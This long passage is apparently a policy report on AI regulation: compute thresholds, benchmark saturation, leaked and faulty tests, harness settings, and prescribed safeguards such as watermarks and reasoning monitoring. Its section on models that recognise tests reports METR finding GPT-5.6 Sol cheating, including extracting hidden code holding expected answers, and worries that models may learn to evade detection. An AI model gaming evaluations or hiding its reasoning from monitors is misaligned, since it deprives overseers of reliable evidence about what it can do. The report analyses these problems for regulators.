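In Ord's reading, the computation a developer uses to produce its own training material counts towards the EU's threshold. If a company instead trains on answers from another developer's large model, it hasn't performed that model's computation, so the count for its own model can stay low. To address this, the bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models that a developer distils from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

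The remaining gains come from what people build around a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the non-model gains into types. Inference gain comes from the extra thinking already described. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts and several models working together. Asset gain comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise.

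One of their examples of systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. For inference gain, they cite Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a very small model. A new technique for combining the model's own answers raised it to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, which puts it far below every threshold in force. By the 6ND formula, it would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3 used about 15 trillion.

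Goemans and colleagues criticize the general practice of governing AI by examining models before release, rather than statutory thresholds in particular. They want to supplement it with rules for systems, companies and cloud providers. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome a law that shared its duties with others, though they expect rules about models to remain important. They also raise the best objection to their own argument: the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, mostly used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that better tools add to a strong model's lead and do less for a weak one. They reply that the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of capability still grows, even if the most capable systems all use the largest models.

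### How far can thinking replace training?

A threshold could still work if extra inference helped a small model only a little. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wrote the paper as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on large training runs, but the views in it are his own.

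He grouped models by training computation and compared their test scores at different inference budgets. On a set of difficult science questions, the best models from the group around 10^25 FLOP had to generate about 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent. The best from the group around 10^24 FLOP could reach the same score, but needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many.

Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training by a factor of ten requires 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 factors of ten. His token counts give 14 times as much, or 1.16 factors of ten, so the 1.4 may be a slip. The discrepancy hardly matters for the dispute, because 1.4 is roughly the inverse of Ord's exchange rate (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If 14-fold is right, replacing training takes less additional inference than Ord assumed. Token counts also overstate the additional computation, since a smaller model generally uses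 less computation per token.

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ord's example works only if this continues across a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period he examined, with scores levelling off or falling beyond a certain number of tokens. At any given token budget, models with more training scored higher. He concludes that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP probably can't match one trained with 10^27, and that thresholds remain usable.

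His comparison mixes models from different companies and years, so better methods may explain part of what he attributes to computation. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids most of that problem, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model, which took nine times as much computation to train, scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token of thinking on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service conversations.

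Ord had already named plateaus as the main limit on his argument, but he also noted that companies keep pushing them back. OpenAI, for example, showed o3 using 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, because the number of tokens that models can use before their scores level off has generally grown. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the price of running one standard set of tests at a fixed level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate varies widely with the performance level chosen. Cheaper inference lets more people afford long thinking and lowers the cost of synthetic training data for distillation.

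The evidence supports a moderate version of Ord's claim. At least on some tasks, paying for a model to think longer can make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, but making up for a thousandfold difference is so far mostly hypothetical. Ord seems to have moderated his claim too. In February he wrote of "breaking" governance by compute thresholds. By October he had changed the word to "complicate" and added that the most capable models would probably still be those with a great deal of training.

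### Which errors matter for a first filter?

Defenders of thresholds want to use training compute to decide which models get a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend it only as a first filter, and so do Schuett and colleagues.

For a filter used like that, including too many models is a less serious error than including too few. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to assess it and the regulator has to read the results, but neither has to do more. Existing laws only partly work this way, because crossing the threshold itself triggers substantial duties. In the EU, a developer can at least try to rebut the presumption. California has no similar option, although its revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. The burden is tolerable with 33 models, but several hundred could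 overwhelm a small agency, which would then give less attention to the models that need it most.

Under-inclusion is worse than over-inclusion because nobody re-examines a model that the threshold misses. Some misses are less worrying, though. If a frontier company releases a small reasoning model, the regulator already knows the company from its larger models. If an outsider adds tools to a large model, the threshold has still caught the model, and whether anyone thinks to test it with those tools is a matter for evaluations. The serious misses are models from developers that have nothing above the threshold, because no regulator is watching those developers. The risk is greater if they publish the weights, since nobody can then recall the model.

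The filter is still useful largely because such developers usually follow the frontier at some distance. If a new danger first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, regulators can study it before it appears in models trained with less compute. With efficiency tripling each year, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP will require less than 10^25 after about 25 months. Across the range of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues give, the delay is between 17 months and almost four years.

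Longer thinking can eliminate that delay on tasks where it works well. Ord says it helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Finding security flaws is partly that kind of task. He also observes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers, and so can use a great deal of computation on each. The warning time is therefore shortest for some of the uses regulators fear most.

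All of this assumes that the threshold only starts an inquiry. MIRI's proposed treaty would instead prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Safety under the ban would depend entirely on the 10^24 limit, and every gain in efficiency or inference would let developers build something more dangerous while obeying it. Even Ruiloba Portilla, who thinks thresholds still work, says they should allow for the extra capability that inference can add.

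The two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections to a threshold. Raising the number shortens the list of covered models but leaves more capable ones below the threshold, and lowering it does the reverse. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, at 10^24 for example, for models specially trained to use long inference, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear than a single number. The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities addresses the missed models more directly, because the threshold can rise with the frontier while the Commission designates dangerous models below it. However, the Commission must first notice such a model and then have a reliable way to find out what it can do.

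## How long does an evaluation named in a rule stay informative?

A regulator usually has to test a model to find out what it can do. Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, and a law could name one and attach duties to the score. A score measures capability more directly than training computation does. But the benchmark has to stay informative for as long as the rule applies, and several well-known ones stopped being informative in less than two years.

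| Benchmark | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | August 2024: OpenAI publishes it | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores on it | 18 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | February 2026: OpenAI recommends it as a replacement | July 2026: OpenAI withdraws the recommendation | 5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | July 2025: the best score is 6.3% | September 2026: the best score is 97.6%, on a corrected set | 14 |
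| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | March 2026: release | September 2026: a model scores 99.9% under one of two set-ups | 6 |

A named test can stop being informative in four ways. Models can reach its maximum score. Its questions can leak into training data or turn out to be faulty. Its results can come to depend on tools and settings that the rule doesn't specify. And models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

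### Reaching the maximum score

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. Each problem in Tier 4, the hardest part, came out of a research project lasting several weeks, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the technology consultancy Digital Applied. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that in July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3 per cent and most other leading models had solved nothing.

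GPT-5 Pro then solved 13 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 88 per cent in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September, a figure that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* takes from OpenAI's own tables. OpenAI's model solved 40 of the 41 private problems that count towards the score. A stronger model could solve only one more, so the test is what researchers call saturated and can't show how much stronger the next model is.

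Even specialists find it hard to predict when this will happen. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its publications, Epoch estimated that less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day. Eight months later Fable 5 solved about 87 per cent of the easier tiers. (Part of the earlier ceiling may have consisted of faulty problems, which Epoch had not yet found.)

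Other tests have also become less informative. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, clearly saturated. METR distrusts its own time-horizon measurements above 16 hours, and Epoch AI now describes that measure as saturated too.

### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI selected them from 1,699 candidates after three software engineers had reviewed each one. For each bug, the model receives a description and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests.

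Despite this care, engineers found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems they re-examined for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). These were the problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected correct repairs.

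Those defects affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so models were probably already close to the practical maximum.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it used release notes from its training data to supply a setting missing from the task description. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

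OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model can score 80.3 per cent only by passing some of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests that accept incomplete repairs, so faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

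OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it might want to discard one on which its rivals do well. But anyone can check the examples of defects and leaks it published, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Keeping an evaluation's problems private protects against leaks, but the problems can still contain errors. Most FrontierMath problems are private, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the full set. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Human reviewers had earlier found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied, and the other errors went unnoticed until an AI-assisted audit.

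### Results that depend on tools and settings

A score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

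In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. Switching to the adapter raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

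OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when the company switched on those two features. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra confirmed that the features make a large difference to scores.

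ARC Prize regards both scores as correct but says they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. A regulator concerned about misuse should probably care more about the adapter score, because users get those tools. But a law that specified only "the score on ARC-AGI-3" would not settle which score counts. TNW has already confused the two. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness.

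Less visible settings change too. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised each model's token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. In January 2026 it re-graded old answers after finding a fault in its grading program. When it tested Grok 4 in July 2025, technical errors interrupted 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those as wrong. Somebody has to make such decisions, and legislators are unlikely to anticipate them.

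A model's safeguards can also lower its score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to an older model. Some evaluators counted the older model's answers, while others tried to exclude them. This choice is crucial in a test of dangerous capability, because a refusal is weak evidence of what someone could extract after getting past the safeguard.

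### Models that recognise a test

Models can recognise that they are being evaluated, and METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a model might behave better in a test than elsewhere, or look for a way to score well without doing the task.

METR found a great deal of the latter. On its standard harness, Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depends on how METR counts these attempts:

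- If they count as failures, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. A rule that applied above 40 hours would cover the model under two of the scoring methods and exempt it under the third, and it isn't obvious which method a legislature should use. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if the aim is to measure programming. But a regulator worried about hacking might see successfully breaking into the answer key as evidence of the skill it is looking for.

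Even if models cheat less in future, the problem may not have gone away. METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release can't settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### A statute from July 2025

Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. Skill at mathematics isn't dangerous in itself, but this benchmark is a useful example because its history is unusually well documented. The threshold would have been eight times the best score at the time, which would presumably have seemed a comfortable margin.

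| Date | What happened | Effect under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini leads with 6.3% | None |
| November 2025 | Epoch raises the token budget tenfold | None yet, but later scores will be higher |
| May 2026 | A Google system scores 48%, without the usual limits on computation | Still just below the line |
| 12 June 2026 | Epoch corrects the test | At least five leading systems score above 50% |
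| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% | The test has almost no room left to rank new models |

The correction matters most, because a private organisation changed its answer key and thereby gave new legal duties to models that were already on the market. GPT-5.5, which had scored about 35 per cent in April, scored 72.5 per cent on the corrected version. GPT-5.5 Pro went from 39.6 per cent, the figure in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, to about 78 per cent.

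The faulty problems may not explain the whole jump, and some of it could come from differences between the two runs. GPT-5.5's scores correspond to about 17 correct answers before the correction and 29 after it. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so they can explain the whole gain only if the model solved practically all of them.

The legislature could have avoided the surprise by permanently requiring the original version, but then the errors would have become part of the law. If all 19 faulty problems rejected correct answers, a perfect model would score 62 per cent (31 ÷ 50). To exceed 50 per cent, a model would have to solve about 81 per cent of the sound problems. With its June results, Fable 5 would score about 55 per cent, and GPT-5.5 Pro would score about 48. The 50 per cent threshold would therefore be far more lenient than the drafters intended.

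Small benchmarks also leave uncertainty about models that score near a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.1 per cent on the corrected set, plus or minus 7.8 points, so its true score could be above or below 50 per cent. As with the trial of novices, the drafters would have to specify how to treat the margin of error.

The rule would have covered none of these systems for eleven months, and then five leading ones at once. The 50 per cent line separated the most capable models from their close rivals for hardly any time. If the statute had taken as long to reach enforcement as the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, it would have started to apply in March 2028, 18 months after Astra's result.

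### What is a saturated test still good for?

The statute is still useful. If the legislature wanted extra safeguards for every model with at least a certain level of ability, a model that passed the trigger in June 2026 still meets that description in September. Nearly all later models will pass it too, so the rule will keep applying to them. The rule becomes over-inclusive only if that level of ability stops being dangerous, for example because defences have improved.

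Once nearly every new frontier model exceeds the threshold, the rule's effect depends on what it requires of those models. Requiring extra safeguards may be reasonable, but a ban on releasing any model above the threshold would block almost all new frontier models.

Developers can use a low score on a hard test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability and so doesn't need a particular safeguard. Once models score near 100 per cent, the test can no longer provide that evidence. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, especially if the test covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

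The direction of errors in test scores matters more than their size. Leaked answers raise scores, so a rule that requires safeguards above a certain score may apply them to a model that has only memorised the test. This wastes money but is fairly safe. Faulty answer keys, a poor test harness and refusals lower scores, which can leave a capable model without safeguards.

### Tests of cyber and biological risk

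There is some evidence from cyber security that tests regulators would actually use go out of date in the same way as tests of mathematics or puzzles. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5. On a similar test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 and Sol 30.3, so that test can still measure progress.

Familiarity with the vulnerabilities in the test may also have inflated Astra's perfect score. According to noze, Astra's score drops from 100 per cent to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test could be harder, but a gap like this would also appear if the model had recognised publicly described flaws in the original. Even then, the original score has some meaning, because many real computers run old software with known flaws, and an attacker can exploit a flaw whether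 the model remembers it or works it out.

There is less public evidence for biology. GPQA includes biology questions, and its saturation suggests that written questions about scientific knowledge will not stay useful for long. A controlled trial with novices in a laboratory tests something closer to the real danger and is less likely to reach a ceiling soon. But it needs many participants, and developers may release several new models before the results are out. Its questions can't leak in the same way, but its result can still go out of date because it applies only to the model and tools that the participants used.

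### Can the rule be written to last longer?

A rule could name a class of tests rather than a single test, for instance "a recognised test of advanced cyber capability". Developers could then switch tests when one stops being informative, but they could also choose one that suits them. With a limit of 50 per cent, the rule would cover Astra if it were tested on ExploitBench but not if it were tested on ExploitGym. Developers already highlight very different benchmarks. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a study of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, in which 63.2 per cent of the highlighted benchmarks appeared in only one developer's releases.

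A law could also require the questions to be kept secret and replaced regularly. Epoch already withholds 20 of FrontierMath's original 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, which paid for the test and has access to the other 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the withheld problems and only 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce, though with so few problems the difference isn't statistically significant. But withholding problems didn't stop the test from saturating, and secrecy means fewer outsiders can spot mistakes.

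When models score near the maximum on a test, replacing its questions with harder ones can make it informative again. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) introduced a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra scored 3 per cent. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 the same month, so a statute that switched from Tier 4 to the new test but kept its 50 per cent threshold would no longer cover any of the models it had covered before. The statute would therefore need a new threshold, or a provision that it still covers any model at least as capable as those already covered.

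A public institute with the power to choose the test could handle most of these problems. It could retire saturated tests, correct faulty ones, set the harness and decide how to score cheating. To choose the settings, it could ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, as Goemans and colleagues suggest. This is a better guide than a minimal harness or an unlimited budget because it starts from the people who might misuse the model. The institute would test with ordinary tools and little money if the concern were amateurs, and with far more of both if it were a hostile government.

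The institute would need legal rights of access to do this well. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited reasoning, but did so voluntarily, under a confidentiality agreement that required the company's approval before publication. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't rely on such an arrangement as formal oversight.

An institute might be able to keep up. Two of the people who build Epoch AI's tests argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation is less alarming than it looks, partly because AI can speed up the development of new benchmarks. OpenAI also reports that AI models now help it find faults that were once too costly to look for.

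New tests will probably be harder to administer, however. Epoch suggests replacing the old benchmarks with tests that give up at least one of four convenient features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks at which human experts still do better than AI. Longer tasks make each evaluation slower and more expensive. Without easy grading, assessors have to judge the quality of the work, and a developer can dispute their judgement. The score may stay informative for longer, but the rule loses much of the certainty that a named test and a number were supposed to provide.

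## What happens when a rule prescribes a particular safeguard?

A safeguard works against certain failures in a certain kind of system. It may stop working if developers change the system or attackers change their methods, but a rule that names it will still require developers to use it.

The worst effect of requiring a weak safeguard is that the regulator and the public wrongly take compliance as a sign of protection. The developer also spends money on the weak safeguard and has less reason to adopt a better one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the required safeguard costs $2 million a year and a better one costs $3 million. Switching would cost the developer an extra $1 million a year without the rule, but $3 million with it, because the developer would have to keep the old safeguard as well. Schuett and colleagues list weak incentives to innovate and a box-ticking attitude to compliance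 among the disadvantages of specific rules.

### A clause that requires human feedback

Schuett and colleagues imagine a clause requiring reinforcement learning from human feedback. It would have looked sensible in early 2023, since OpenAI had used the method to train ChatGPT. In this method, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

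Developers have since found ways to replace parts of this procedure. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, an AI system uses written principles to judge which answers are less harmful. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, uses human comparisons but needs neither the second model nor reinforcement learning. The table shows how the clause, read literally, would apply to four imaginary developers.

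| What the developer does | Does it comply? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on human comparisons without reinforcement learning | No | Perhaps the same as with the required method |
| Has an AI system compare the answers, using written principles | No | Depends on the principles and on how well the system applies them |
| Uses human raters briefly, then trains for months by other methods | Yes | The later training may undo what the model learned from the raters |
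| Tells its raters to prefer helpful answers, even to dangerous requests | Yes | The model becomes less safe |

The last developer could have exploited the clause on the day it took effect, because it named a tool without saying what to use it for. The drafters could add that raters must prefer refusals to dangerous requests, or that the human feedback must come last. But each addition assumes something about how developers train models, so it may go out of date too. A court could also read "human feedback" broadly enough to cover the first two developers, but companies would lose some of the certainty that a specific rule is supposed to give them.

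Even if training methods never changed, the clause would become less useful as models took on harder work. Human feedback helps only when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can see whether a model has refused to explain how to make a poison, but few can find a deliberate flaw in a 5,000-line program, so raters may reward work that merely looks right. The developer would still comply, because the clause doesn't require raters who can judge the work.

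### Marking AI-generated content

Several techniques can mark content as AI-generated, and each has its own weaknesses. One kind of watermark for text influences the model's choice of words. Before each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, then makes the model more likely to pick from one of them. Someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves. In unmarked text, about half of them should, so the test measures how far the count exceeds half:

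z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Here G is the number of favoured words and T is the total number of words. If 130 words out of 200 are favoured, z is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

If somebody uses another model to replace half the words, the 100 surviving words will include about 65 favoured ones, and the 100 new words will include about 50 by chance. The total is then about 115, and z falls to 2.1, a score that unmarked text reaches in about one passage in 60. A university that used this score as its threshold when checking thousands of essays would accuse many innocent students.

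A law that required this watermark by name would therefore provide less protection as rewriting tools became cheaper and better. The watermark also wouldn't suit images, and anyone who ran a published model on their own computer could leave out the watermarking software. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that marking techniques were still somewhat unreliable and that tampering could defeat watermarks. But they thought rules on marking could be rather specific, because lawmakers could adapt existing standards from other fields. They wanted standards for newer problems, such as identifying the work of AI agents, to stay fairly abstract.

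Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, without naming a technique. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. When someone invents a better watermark, the duty can become stricter without an amendment. But a provider with a weak watermark can claim that nothing better is feasible at a reasonable cost, and the regulator needs considerable expertise to prove otherwise.

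This duty applies to systems that reach the market on or after 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission will also encourage codes of practice on marking and assess whether following them is enough to comply. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission may set common rules itself, so providers could still eventually have to use a prescribed technique.

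The amending law takes a similar approach to AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. It bans systems made for that purpose. Where such images are only a foreseeable result, the ban applies if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law lets the provider choose the safeguards.

### Can a rule keep its own safeguard working?

Some safeguards depend on how developers build their models. One is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this monitoring was less reliable for its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, than for the model's predecessor. A rule that prescribed this monitoring would have required the same work for both models but given less protection with the newer one.

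Astra's use of a looped Transformer architecture also alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

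Kokotajlo's proposal challenges the assumption that technology changes independently of the law, which is part of the case against prescriptive rules. Developers choose their architectures, so a binding standard could stop them from choosing one that defeats a valuable safeguard. The rule would then last longer because it slowed the change that would have made it obsolete.

Such a standard would have to cover every leading developer, or those that complied could lose business to competitors with more efficient designs. It would also need a good measure of monitorability. If it only banned looped Transformers, developers could comply by using another design that was just as hard to monitor. If monitoring turned out to be less useful than expected, the industry would have given up better designs for little benefit. The approach therefore suits a safeguard that is hard to replace and that experts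 have good reason to trust.

### Regular password changes

Computer security has a longer history of prescribed safeguards, and one of them, the regular password change, lasted well after experts had turned against it. For decades many organisations made people change their passwords at fixed intervals, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once recommended the practice. The reasoning was that a thief can use a stolen password only until its owner changes it. With a change every 90 days, a password stolen at a random moment remains valid for 45 days on average. Regular changes therefore help against a thief who waits for months, but not against one who uses the password the same afternoon.

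The requirement also changed how people chose passwords. NIST explains that users tend to pick weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. When they do, they often make a small, predictable change, such as increasing a number by one. Anyone who knows the old password can easily guess the new one, and NIST concludes that the practice gives "a false sense of security".

The rule also takes up employees' time. If an organisation makes each of its 10,000 employees change a password four times a year, and each change takes five minutes, they spend more than 3,300 hours a year on it. That is about two people's full-time work, not counting help desk calls about forgotten passwords.

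NIST took eight years to go from advising against mandatory periodic password changes to barring them. In 2017 it said that organisations "should not" require such changes, which in its terminology discourages a practice without prohibiting it. The stricter "shall not" appeared in a draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) and in the final version (2025). An organisation that still requires periodic changes no longer conforms to the guidelines.

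Other rulebooks changed more slowly. The security standard that payment card companies impose on businesses required password changes at least every 90 days in version 3.2.1, which remained valid until 31 March 2024, nearly seven years after NIST changed its advice. Where a password is the only form of identification, version 4.0, published in 2022, lets businesses either keep the 90-day change or continuously assess each account's security. jpluimers (2025) wrote in *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically* that such organisations deserved public shaming. Some websites still ask for a new password every month or two.

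The delay between rulebooks is strong evidence that a safeguard can remain required after the reasons for it no longer hold. The history is weaker evidence that technology made the rule obsolete, because people probably made predictable changes from the beginning and the rule may never have worked as well as its supporters thought.

NIST's 2025 guidelines still contain plenty of specific requirements, rather than replacing the old rule with a general duty to keep accounts secure. For example, a password that is the only form of identification must have at least 15 characters, and organisations must reject any password on a list of common or stolen ones. They must also force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password, whereas the 90-day rule forced one in case someone had. NIST already required changes on evidence of a compromise when it began to discourage scheduled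 ones, and it kept that requirement when it barred scheduled changes.

### Safeguards that last longer

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are a small test of the claim that reporting and record-keeping duties depend little on how a model works. For some high-risk systems, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models, the European Union now requires providers to report serious incidents to its AI Office instead of national authorities. The legislators kept the existing rules on when and how to report. They also allowed the AI Office to order companies to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance, without listing file types or training records that might soon be out of date.

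Protection for whistleblowers should last for a similar reason. An employee can recognise that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, whatever method produced the model, and the threat of dismissal discourages reporting just as much. The rule would become weaker mainly if fewer employees saw the relevant work, for instance because AI systems did much of the testing.

Schuett and colleagues argue that rules about reporting software flaws can also be fairly specific, since companies have run reporting programmes for years. Good practice includes legal protection for people who report flaws, clear payment terms, and permission to publish a flaw after a set number of days, which encourages the company to fix it quickly.

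The same deadline could do harm if the flaw is in an AI model. Developers often don't know how to block a technique that gets around a model's training, so publishing it might help attackers before anyone can respond. A rule that worked well for ordinary software would fail here because it assumes the company can fix the flaw in time. Schuett and colleagues still want companies to accept such reports, respond promptly where they can, and protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

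Schuett and colleagues place security for model weights midway between general principles and specific rules. The right controls depend on the details of each company's systems, and specialists are uncertain about attacks specific to AI. But national security experts have long experience of protecting valuable secrets, and much of it applies to weights.

### What makes a safeguard age quickly?

A safeguard goes out of date quickly when it depends on something that developers or attackers are likely to change. The table compares the examples on this basis.

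| Safeguard | What it depends on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback in training | Raters who can recognise bad behaviour | Work too hard for them to judge, or later training |
| A named text watermark | Most of the original words surviving | Better rewriting tools |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Reasoning that reliably shows what the model is doing | New architectures or training methods |
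| Limits on access to weights | Control over staff and computers | New kinds of attack, or publication of the weights |
| Incident reporting | People who notice an incident and know whom to tell | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who see the work | Fewer employees involved in it |

The first three depend heavily on the model or its output. Developers change their models for commercial reasons, and some people have reason to look for ways around a watermark. The last two depend mostly on people and institutions, which change more slowly. Access limits depend on both people and computers. They may work for years against a careless employee but for much less time against a foreign intelligence service.

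A requirement's wording also affects how long it lasts. NIST requires organisations to store passwords in a scrambled form, so that a thief who steals the file has to test guesses one by one. A setting called the cost factor determines how much computation each guess takes. NIST recommends setting it as high as practical and raising it as computers improve, so the protection can get stronger without a change to the requirement. Faster computers would have made a fixed number inadequate.

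Drafters can write a rule that strengthens a safeguard as technology improves only when they know what has to increase and how to measure it. For password storage, they can calculate how many guesses a faster computer could make. Nobody can similarly calculate how much human feedback a more capable model needs, or whether more of it would help at all.

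## How does a goal-based duty leave the means open and hold the outcome fixed?

The bare goal in the table of four wordings is that a model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It includes no test or safeguard, so an engineer can't act on it directly. The developer first has to turn it into claims that somebody can check, which it can do in a safety case.

### From the law to the safety case

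Buhl and colleagues describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The regulator makes the goal precise, or leaves this to the developer. One possible version is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
2. The developer breaks the goal into smaller claims about its system. If all of them are true, the system meets the goal.
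3. It supports each claim with evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or the failure of hired attackers to defeat a safeguard.
4. It states the scope of the argument: who may use the model, with which tools, for how long, and which changes would require a new safety case.
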